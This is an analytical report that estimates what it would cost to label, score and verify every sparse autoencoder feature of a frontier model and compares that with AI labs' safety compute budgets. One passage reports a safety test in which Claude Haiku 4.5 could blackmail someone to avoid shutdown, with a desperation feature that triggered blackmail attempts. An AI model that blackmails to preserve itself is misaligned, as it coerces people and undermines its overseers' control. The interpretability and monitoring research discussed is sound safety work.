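| Source | Model | Work included | Per feature | 3.4 billion features |
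|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, October 2026 | Jev | Detection, 100 passages | $0.0006 | $2 million |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Label and test, 5 passages | $0.0009 | $3 million |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Label and test, 5 passages | $0.0057 | $19 million |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 70b | Detection, 100 passages | $0.0059 | $20 million |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026 | GPT-4o mini | Label with four revisions, 24 passages per test | $0.0061 | $21 million |
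| Chen, October 2026 | Jev | Simulation, 100 passages | $0.0093 | $32 million |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | Label and tests, 250 real passages plus invented ones | $0.0235 | $80 million |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 70b | Simulation, 100 passages | $0.036 | $122 million |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Detection, 100 passages | $0.055 | $187 million |
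| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, July 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Label, detection and fuzzing | $0.093 | $315 million |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 (calculated) | Label with four revisions, 24 passages per test | $0.124 | $420 million |
| Jedryszek and Crook, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 40 odd-one-out tests, no label | $0.205 | $700 million |

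Three of the estimates fall between $19 million and $21 million by coincidence, since they cover different work. EleutherAI's $19 million covers using a strong model to write a label and check it very lightly. The $20 million from Paulo and colleagues covers a much longer test with a weaker model, but no label. InterpAgent's $21 million covers using a small model that revises its own work. A company that wanted a strong model, a long test and several revisions would pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

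Which of these a company needs depends on the features. A small model can probably recognise Arabic script as well as a large one, but it may do badly on a feature that a frontier model uses in advanced mathematics. Paulo and colleagues say that describing what activates a feature gets harder as the model under study becomes more capable. The sensible approach would be to label everything cheaply and pay more only where the cheap label scores badly. If the cheap pass cost $0.006 per feature and a tenth of the features then needed work at $0.20 each, the total would be about $88 million, with more than three-quarters of it spent on that tenth.

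Time could also be a constraint. InterpAgent took 176 seconds per feature, so one copy would take about 19,000 years to label 3.4 billion features. To finish in a month, a company would have to run more than 200,000 copies at once.

### Current prices and dead features

Better small models and specialised scorers have lowered the price of an adequate label since 2024, but a label from the best available model now costs more. Anthropic charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same rates that EleutherAI's 2024 figures imply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest models cost more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million tokens cost $8 as input and $40 as output with that model, a fifth less than with its predecessor.

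Labelling is not urgent, so a company could use batch processing, which Anthropic offers at half price for Sonnet 4.5. The next table is based on the token counts above and on the assumptions that Fable 5.2 would get the same discount and would answer as briefly as the older models did, without reasoning first.

| Work included | Per feature | All 3.4 billion | 1.2 billion live features |
|---|---|---|---|
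| Label from Llama 3.1 70b, detection by Jev on 100 passages | $0.0008 | $2.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Fable 5.2: label only | $0.0045 | $15 million | $5 million |
| Fable 5.2: label, detection on 5 passages | $0.0078 | $27 million | $9 million |
| Fable 5.2: label, detection on 100 passages | $0.077 | $263 million | $93 million |
| Fable 5.2: 40 odd-one-out tests, no label | $0.54 | $1.9 billion | $650 million |

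Caching could reduce some of these costs further. About 70% of the input for the 100-passage detection test is instructions that never change, and with Fable 5.2, stored input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Anthropic lets customers combine this saving with the batch discount. If the prompts are long enough to qualify, the 100-passage bill would fall from $263 million to about $105 million for all the features, or $37 million for the live ones.

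The column for live features is more realistic, because nobody can label a dead feature. But the saving from skipping dead features depends on how the company trained its dictionaries. Better training would make the dictionaries more useful, but it would also leave more live features to label. OpenAI's training methods might leave 3.2 billion, which would raise the 100-passage bill from $93 million to $244 million.

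The cost of labelling also depends on the text used to look for activity. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features from Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. When they cut the text into excerpts of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired. With excerpts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share was 5%. With 256-token excerpts of text closer to the training data, it was 1%. A poor choice of text could therefore reduce a company's bill, because features that never fire don't get labelled.

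Jedryszek and Crook tried skipping more features. They trained their dictionary three times from different random starts and tested only the features from one run that reappeared in the other two. This would cut the cost for their full dictionary from $420 to $43. The same proportional saving would cut the $700 million estimate for the reference case to about $71 million. Training two extra sets of dictionaries would add between $8 million and $46 million at the costs in the last section, which is worth paying at this price but may not be at EleutherAI's.

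The filter kept only 9 of the 17 features that passed the odd-one-out test, and it dropped four of the five that responded to functional sites in proteins, such as places where zinc binds. A simpler filter, which kept features that mostly fire on one type of amino acid, retained 14 of the 17 and needed no extra dictionaries. That filter has no obvious equivalent for most features of a language model.

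### Costs outside the labelling model's bill

The prices above don't include finding the passages. To collect 40 examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens, a company has to run the model and all 100 encoders over about 40 million tokens, which would cost roughly $4,000 at the computing prices in the last section. Features that fire once in a billion tokens need a thousand times as much text, which would raise the cost to about $4 million. The company could avoid much of this cost by saving examples while it trains the dictionaries.

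Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to miss features that depend on a longer stretch of text. Showing Fable 5.2 forty passages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $0.16 per label at the batch price, or $192 million for all the live features. If only a tenth of the features needed passages that long, labelling that tenth would cost $19 million.

The cost formula also includes a causal test for every feature. Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up, and measure whether the altered text makes the label easier to guess. They don't give a price for the test. With ten prompts and 100 tokens for each prompt and its continuation, it would take about one cent of computing per feature on a model that uses 2 trillion parameters for every token, or $13 million for the live features, plus the cost of the scoring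 model. The real figure would probably be higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at processing existing text.

All of these costs would be far lower for neurons. The 100-layer model in the third section has 4 million neurons, or 8 million units if positive and negative outputs are labelled separately. Using Fable 5.2 to label these units and test each label on 100 passages would cost about $620,000, and running 40 odd-one-out tests on each unit would cost $4.4 million. A $20 million budget would allow $2.50 per unit, enough for an AI agent to run a series of experiments on each one, compared with less than two cents per live feature in the reference case.

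## What it takes to know that the labels are right

At the prices in the last section, a company could label the 1.2 billion live features of the reference case and score every label automatically for between $1 million and $100 million. Recent studies show that a label can score well even if it is wrong or the model does not use the feature in the way the label suggests. The checks that would catch these errors cost far more.

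### High scores without reading the label

In October 2026, Chen examined the data that scoring models use in fuzzing tests, which check whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The data covered 500 random features from GPT-2 small and came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

Neuronpedia cuts these passages to 17 tokens, with the feature's strongest activity in the middle. The ninth token is therefore nearly always marked in passages where the feature is active, and almost never in the inactive passages used for comparison. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked does not use the label at all, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

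Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version the site had used. If the software had instead placed the marks in inactive passages completely at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 regardless of where they were.

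Other pipelines have similar flaws. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in inactive passages. It also tests each feature's label on 50 passages, 10 of which it had already shown to the model that wrote the label. OpenAI's neuron data lists each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else has a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, higher than GPT-4's 0.160 and Jev's 0.197.

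It is less clear that these flaws have misled anyone. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer in only 16 stored cases for each scoring model, and the models rarely made the same mistake in those cases. Chen also had Jev score 49 features on longer passages cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen concludes that the test showed no harm to the rankings, although one scorer and 49 features are not enough to rule it out. A company labelling a whole dictionary would also care about the level of the scores, because it would probably use a cutoff to decide which labels needed more work.

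Most of the repairs Chen proposes take little work. Researchers can cut passages at random points, mark inactive passages in the same way as active ones, and report each score next to the best score possible without the label. Chen has tried the random cuts but not the new marks. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. On the randomly cut passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score clearly depended on the labels.

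### Good labels for random models

Even a scorer that reads the label carefully can give high scores to features that reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of open Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on them, and labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. For the larger models, labels for the random version often scored about as well as labels for the trained one, even though a random model can't do anything useful.

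The likely reason is that a random network still responds similarly to each occurrence of the same word, so a dictionary can find features for particular words, which are easy to label and check. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, the scores fell almost to chance.

Bricken and colleagues, however, found that label scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw larger gaps among their smallest models. Sparse autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. For language models, Heap and colleagues found that it helps to count how many different tokens activate a feature. This number rises in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract, but stays low in random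 models.

Repeating the training is another possible check, because a feature with a plausible label may not reappear in a second run, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out. A second set of dictionaries for the reference case would cost between $4 million and $23 million, which is affordable. The labels may offer a cheaper check. In the same researchers' study of GPT-2, GPT-5 could distinguish stable features from unstable ones 88% of the time from the labels alone, because labels for unstable features more often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

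*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the model intact and made the dictionary partly random instead. In the best-performing version, each feature's direction started at random and could move by at most about 37 degrees during training. The labels for these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal dictionary. The partly random features were also about as good at picking out concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing single facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

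This result is less damaging to dictionaries than it looks, because a direction can learn a lot by moving 37 degrees. A direction that far from its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Dictionaries with fixed directions did much worse, explaining 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85% and scoring around 0.6 for changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one chip, so a developer could easily run the same comparison on a small model before trusting its scores on a large one.

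### Labels that are too broad

Scores can also miss a label that is too broad, such as "stop" for a feature that is active on the word only after "don't" or "can't". Gao and colleagues use this example, from OpenAI's earlier work, to show how a label can have good recall but poor precision:

recall = share of the feature's activity that the label covers

precision = share of the cases covered by the label in which the feature is active

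Suppose a feature is active whenever "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", and at no other time. The label "stop" has perfect recall, because the feature is never active without the word. If only one in 20 uses of "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", the label's precision is 5%.

Poor precision is hard to detect when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in a million, and its label describes something that appears in one passage in 10,000. In a million passages, the label fits 100 and the feature is active in one, so the label's precision is 1%. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. The chance that any of the 50 inactive passages would contain what this label describes is only 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

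A scoring model would have to read about 100,000 passages of ordinary text to find ten that match this label. At 32 tokens each, that would cost about $13 per feature at Claude Fable 5.2's batch price, or $15 billion if every live feature needed it. A small model could search for likely matches much more cheaply, but would miss some of the unusual ones. Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4, and used simple word patterns as labels instead. They expect overly broad labels to become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

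A cheaper approach is to have a language model write new passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages in which a feature was active, asked for ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded to them. The test did not use labels, so a bad label could not explain a failure. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, almost the same as the 83% for passages that did activate it.

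Failures like these matter for safety because people may be reassured when a feature doesn't respond. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only half of them, an auditor who relies on it will miss the other half. If 6% of the live features in the reference case had this problem, about 73 million features would be affected. The true share could well be higher, since Tian and colleagues found that features respond less reliably in larger dictionaries. They also had to leave out 79% of the features in dictionaries of a million, because those features either were too rare to supply 15 examples or stopped responding when the text was shortened.

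### A label may not describe what the feature does

Most labels are based on the text that activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that this leaves out half of what a feature is. In the equations from the first section, the pattern **e** determines when a feature is active, and the direction **d** is what the feature contributes to the activation. Later layers respond to **d**, and training doesn't require **e** and **d** to have the same meaning.

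The concept that activates a feature can differ from the one it promotes in the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words about tourism, but turning it up makes the model more likely to name places such as Malibu and Kauai. Another feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", for no apparent reason. The paper compared what activated and what was promoted by 215 features that could be described well, and the two concepts differed in 70.7% of them. Most of these pairs had an understandable connection, like tourism and destinations, but for 7% of all the features no connection could be found.

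The difference can matter even when two features appear to mean the same thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on the word "green" and promote words for green. When a model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about colour codes in software. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed its answer to the code for blue.

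Anthropic's team then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one, and scored the rankings so that 0 means always putting the right feature first and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated the features. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also had information about the later features that each candidate influences, and to 0.355 when the words each candidate promotes were added, which is still far from reliable.

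The same problem came up in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The team examined several features related to desperation. Turning up one of them made the model attempt blackmail, but turning up the others did not. Someone who read only the labels could easily have picked the wrong feature to monitor.

Automatic scores do not solve this. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries and compared how well their labels scored with how well their features could steer a model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the dictionary with the better label scores was also better for steering. When they looked only at the features with the strongest effects, the relationship disappeared.

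### How many model runs a causal test needs

The least computationally demanding causal test that Wang and colleagues describe runs the model twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. It shows whether the feature has an effect, but one prompt isn't enough to show what that effect is. The colour-code feature would have looked useless in a test that asked only about grass. Self-repair, described in the second section, can also hide a real effect.

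A more convincing test would take ten prompts that activate the feature and run each one normally, with the feature switched off, and with a comparison feature switched off, which makes 30 runs. Liu and Deng used comparison features of the same strength to check that an effect came from the feature's meaning and not just from disturbing the model. Another 20 runs would check whether the label predicts when the feature activates, using ten passages that should activate it and ten near misses that should not. If the label failed and needed two revisions, each tested the same way, the total would be 150 runs.

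The next table uses the computing prices from earlier sections, with 100 tokens per run and a model that uses 2 trillion parameters for every token.

| Test | Model runs per feature | Computing for 1.2 billion live features |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with and without a change to the feature | 2 | $1.3 million |
| Ten prompts, with and without a change | 20 | $13 million |
| Ten prompts with a comparison feature, plus 20 written passages | 50 | $33 million |
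| The same test in three rounds | 150 | $100 million |

The main expense is paying for a language model to design the tests, read the results and revise the label, rather than the model runs. The agent that Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026 does all of this. For each feature, it writes one description of what activates the feature, another of what the feature promotes, and a third of how the two are connected. The label passes only if at least 80% of the passages that should activate the feature do so, at least 80% of the near misses do not, and a judge model finds that the other two descriptions fit the evidence.

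At the first attempt, only 20 of 250 features passed every part. After up to ten rounds of revision, 200 (80%) did. On 50 features set aside for testing, the pass rate rose from 58% to 92% after the agent had worked on 120 others and saved the methods that helped. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the agent can keep revising until it passes and keeps its best attempt, so a description that passes on the fifth try may have passed partly by luck.

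The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature. At $4 per million tokens, the batch price for input to Fable 5.2, that is about $3 per feature, or $3.6 billion for the live features in the reference case. Caching would lower the cost, and the higher price of output would raise it. The $3.6 billion is about 40 times what it would cost to have the same model write a label for each feature and test it on 100 passages. Even with the agent, a fifth of the features might fail.

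Some features do not need an agent. Liu and Deng work out which words a feature promotes from the model's weights, without any text. Doing this for all 3.4 billion features would cost about $20 in computing if the model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. In at least 88% of pairs, switching off a feature that the method found to promote a clear group of words affected the predicted word more than switching off a comparison feature did. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models they studied promote such a group, and the method can't describe the rest.

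### Paying people to check

If a person spent five minutes checking each label, the 34 million features of a single layer would take 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 person-years of 2,000 hours each. All 3.4 billion features in the reference case would take about 142,000 person-years. Checking only the live features would take 50,000 person-years and cost $5 billion at $50 an hour. Five minutes is not much time to read a label, compare it with 20 or so passages and look at the results of a causal test.

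Online workers are cheaper. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid people to judge whether the concept in a label appeared in an image. Checking one label against every image in their dataset, with three people per image, would have cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by choosing the 90 most informative images, using two people per image, and combining the answers with a statistical method. At that price, checking the live features would cost about $860 million.

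The low price has drawbacks. Oikarinen and colleagues used another AI model to choose the images and help interpret the answers, so people did only part of the checking. They paid $0.06 for 15 images, so a worker would have to judge about one image a second to earn $15 an hour. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, that error rate would produce about 130 false sightings for every real one. The workers could recognise a lizard, but many features of a frontier model concern subjects like programming or advanced mathematics, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept that specialised labels may need expert raters.

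### What a sample can prove

Checking a random sample of 300 labels would take only 25 hours. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 random checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A company that finds all 300 correct can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Checking 300 labels at each of the 100 layers would take just over one person-year and would let the company make a separate claim about each layer.

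The checkers would probably find plenty of errors. If 60 of the 300 labels were wrong, the company would know that the error rate was about 20%, give or take 5 percentage points. That would mean about 240 million of the live features had wrong labels, but the company wouldn't know which ones.

A small sample is almost useless for finding a few dangerous features. If a dictionary of 34 million features contains ten dangerous ones, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.009% chance of including any of them. The table shows how quickly the work grows as the claim gets stronger. Its top three rows assume that the checkers find no errors.

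| Claim about a dictionary of 34 million features, with 95% confidence | Random checks | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong | 300 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Fewer than one in a million are wrong | about 3 million | 125 person-years |
| The sample includes at least one of ten dangerous features | 8.8 million | 370 person-years |
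| The sample includes all ten | 33.8 million | 1,400 person-years |

After a few days of work, a company could therefore honestly say that its list was 99% accurate, but it would have to check nearly the whole list to say that nothing on it was dangerous. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because Olah's argument needs the second claim.

Choosing the sample more carefully can help a great deal. If a filter narrowed the 34 million features to 100,000 and kept all ten dangerous ones, people could check every candidate in about four person-years. But a filter that relies on the labels would drop dangerous features mislabelled as harmless. It would be safer to filter by causal effects, for example by looking for features that make blackmail more likely. The company would then have to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to test for, so it would be doing a targeted audit.

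Checking the labels, even every one of them, also can't show what is missing from the list. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. All four explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, and most of the rare ones were missing.

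### Whether AI agents can replace the checkers

With billions of features, only AI agents could check every label, so it matters how closely their judgments match those of people. Two researchers independently judged whether Liu and colleagues' agent had explained the roles of 40 features well enough, without seeing the automatic scores. One agreed with the automatic judge in 95% of cases and the other in 92.5%, and they agreed with each other in 92.5%. On this task, the judge seems to be about as reliable as another researcher.

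Forty features are too few to reveal much about rare mistakes, though. Even if an agent judged 99.9% of the live features correctly, it would be wrong about 1.2 million of them. Its mistakes might also be concentrated in the features that are hardest to understand. A company could measure the agent's average error rate by having people check a few hundred of its verdicts, but that sample would also be too small to reveal much about rare mistakes.

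A better test of an agent would be to give it labels that are known to be wrong. Shuffled labels are a start, but too easy, because a label about cooking obviously doesn't fit a feature for legal documents. Swapping the labels of similar features would be a harder test. With the two "green" features, for example, the agent would have to notice that their labels had been swapped, which Opus 4.7 could do only slightly better than chance from the activating text alone.

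Using agents built on different models would also help, since two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same evidence as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their judgments matched on 87.1% of decisions about what a feature promotes and 80.4% of decisions about its role. A company could accept the labels that matched and have people review the rest. But if the labels differed for a fifth of the live features, people would have 240 million to review, which would take about 10,000 person-years at five minutes each.

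## How the bill compares with what AI companies spend on safety

At mid-range prices, full coverage of the reference case would cost about $140 million, roughly a seventh of what Anthropic seems to spend in a year on computing for safety research. The comparison is rough because AI companies publish little about their safety budgets, and the best available figure covers one company for one week.

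### Anthropic's 6%

That figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. Between July 13 and July 20, safety research took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development done with AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

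Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it left out work that makes a model both more capable and safer, as well as the computing that runs its safety classifiers (models that screen for dangerous use). It also warns that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing is a poor measure of the share of effort. For example, a researcher who reads transcripts all week is paid a salary but uses hardly any computing.

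Anthropic chose to measure computing partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But it is easier to check the hours of computing than to decide what they were for. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for use in slowing AI development. It prefers counting harmless work as capabilities research to letting capabilities research pass as something else. A safety share measured with that definition could differ a lot from Anthropic's, even if both were calculated from the same logs.

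A single week may also be unusual. If a large training run was under way, the safety share would look smaller than normal.

### From a percentage to a budget

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing puts the company's computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives nearly $10 billion for "compute and infrastructure" in the third quarter, which includes the July week. The two figures may not cover quite the same costs, so it makes sense to use them as the ends of a range.

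The 6% applies only to research and development, so the calculation also needs the share of all computing that goes to research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that research and training made up most of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. Serving customers has probably taken a larger share since then, because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between the two uses, and half seems a reasonable guess for Anthropic now.

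| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs per year | $22.4 billion (second quarter × 4) | $31 billion | $40 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| Share for research and development | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Safety share of that | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Safety computing per year | $540 million | $940 million | $1.4 billion |

The comparisons below use a round budget of $1 billion, so every $10 million of cost is 1% of the budget. They leave out salaries. AI companies rarely say how many people work on interpretability, but a team of 50 at $1 million each, including overheads, would add only $50 million.

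The budget has grown very quickly. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research spending went to safety, the safety budget was about $75 million. Full coverage at today's mid-range prices would have cost nearly twice as much as everything else in that budget combined.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the 20% pledge

For other companies, the public evidence is mostly about total computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half goes to research and OpenAI gives safety 6% of that, as Anthropic does, its safety computing would be worth $1.5 billion a year, but neither share can be inferred from the total. Google DeepMind's safety computing is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the company's total computing at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.6 million Nvidia H100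 chips. The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, partly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among its businesses.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

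The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to computing secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of those is about 21,000 chips, which would have been 1.2% of OpenAI's computing two years later. The share would be higher if OpenAI meant to include chips it had ordered but not yet received, as it may have. So I put more weight on Anthropic's measured week than on any company's pledge.

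Publications are a weaker guide to spending because they reflect what companies choose to publish more than what they pay for. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. The safety share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But commenters pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and that the companies rarely publish their capabilities research, which should count toward the total.

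### The total for the reference case

The table adds up the costs from the last three sections for 1.2 billion live features. The percentages are shares of the $1 billion budget.

| Part of the bill | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary compute | $4 million (0.4%): perfect sparse kernels | $23 million (2.3%): simple program | $113 million (11%): five versions of each dictionary |
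| Labels | $0.2 million (0.02%): Llama 3.1 | $5 million (0.5%): Claude Fable 5.2 | $192 million (19%): Fable 5.2 with long passages |
| Automatic scores | $0.7 million (0.07%): Jev, 100 passages | $32 million (3.2%): Fable 5.2, 100 passages, with caching | $650 million (65%): Fable 5.2, 40 odd-one-out tests |
| Causal tests | $1.3 million (0.1%): one prompt | $81 million (8.1%): 50 model runs | $3.6 billion (360%): an agent that revises its labels |
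| Human checks | $0.1 million (0.01%): 300 labels per layer | $1.3 million (0.1%): 3,000 labels per layer | $5 billion (500%): every live feature |
| Total | $6 million (0.6%) | $142 million (14%) | $9.6 billion (960%) |

The middle figure for causal tests includes $33 million for running the model and about $48 million for Fable 5.2 to write test passages and read the results. The high column counts some work twice because the agent writes its own labels, but removing the duplicates would not change the total much.

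Every line in the middle column is well within the budget. If the true budget is between $540 million and $1.4 billion, the middle total is 10% to 26% of it. The number of live features makes a bigger difference. If OpenAI's training methods kept 93% of the features alive, the middle total would rise to about $340 million.

Finding the features is surprisingly quick for a company of this size. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, the computing that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, could train all 100 dictionaries in under ten hours. (In practice, no company would stop everything else to do this.)

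Careful causal tests and human checks of every feature are the two items that clearly do not fit within a safety budget, and they are what someone using the list as proof of safety would most want. A company could still run the agent on one feature in a hundred for about $36 million, but it would have to choose which ones.

The totals cover one version of one model. For each updated version, fine-tuning the dictionaries and repeating the middle-priced scores and causal tests would cost about $115 million. Four updates in a year would bring the total bill to about $600 million, or 60% of the budget. A company could avoid most of the added cost by rescoring only a sample of features after each update, but it would then rely on old labels for the other features.

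### A billion features per layer, or neurons

The number of units affects the answer far more than any price does. The next table applies the same methods to two other cases: 4 million neurons with positive and negative outputs labelled separately, and a billion live features at each of 100 layers.

| What the company interprets | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 8 million units | $0.1 million (0.01%) | $2 million (0.2%) | $63 million (6%) |
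| Reference case, 1.2 billion live features | $6 million (0.6%) | $142 million (14%) | $9.6 billion (960%) |
| A billion live features per layer, 100 billion in all | $1.2 billion (120%) | $16 billion (1,600%) | $890 billion (89,000%) |

With a billion features per layer, even the cheapest version costs more than the whole safety budget, and most of its cost comes from training the dictionaries. The high estimate exceeds Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

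The most expensive way to interpret neurons, in which an agent investigates every one and a person spends five minutes on each, would take 6% of one year's budget. Interpreting a model with 67 million neurons, the most that would fit in 2 trillion parameters, would cost about $14 million at the middle prices and a little over $1 billion at the high ones. Anyone convinced by Goodfire's evidence has little reason to object to the cost of full coverage.

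### What else the money could buy

Anthropic could pay for any version of the reference case. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, and the $9.6 billion version would take about 7% of it. Chips are harder for Anthropic to get than money. The filing lists a failure to secure enough computing power as a significant risk, and Anthropic buys much of its computing power from competitors.

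This affects how to price the labels. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue. If half of the $5.6 billion it spent on computing went to serving customers, each of those dollars brought in about $4, or perhaps $2 for batch work at half price. The middle bill includes about $85 million of Fable 5.2 at batch prices. Running that work in-house might cost Anthropic only about $40 million, bringing the whole bill to around $100 million. But if customers are waiting for those chips, the company would also lose those sales, so the full price is the better measure.

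*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra computing for safety from a lab's customers with taking it from its capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new models. This gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes customers wait for better services and leaves everyone exposed for longer to each level of AI along the way. If reaching the end of the frontier race would benefit customers enough, it is better to take the computing from customers alone. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research as well.

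In Gan's baseline, shifting computing from customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on the assumption that safety computing produces knowledge that reduces risk. Full coverage would justify a seventh of the budget only if it produced at least as much of that knowledge as other safety work would.

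A company could instead use $142 million to rent about 8,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, and use them to monitor its agents, build tests for hidden goals or investigate incidents like the ones Lindsey describes. It could also pay about 140 researchers $1 million each for a year, if it could hire that many.

I think the shortage of researchers is the best economic argument for full coverage. The middle version needs about 25,000 hours of human checking, or 12 or 13 person-years, plus a small team of engineers. Nearly everything else is computing. If Anthropic is right that safety research usually doesn't need much computing, a safety team may have chips it can't use well because it has too few people to design experiments. A large automated project would then displace little other work, but it would displace a great deal in a team that was short of chips, as OpenAI's was in 2024.

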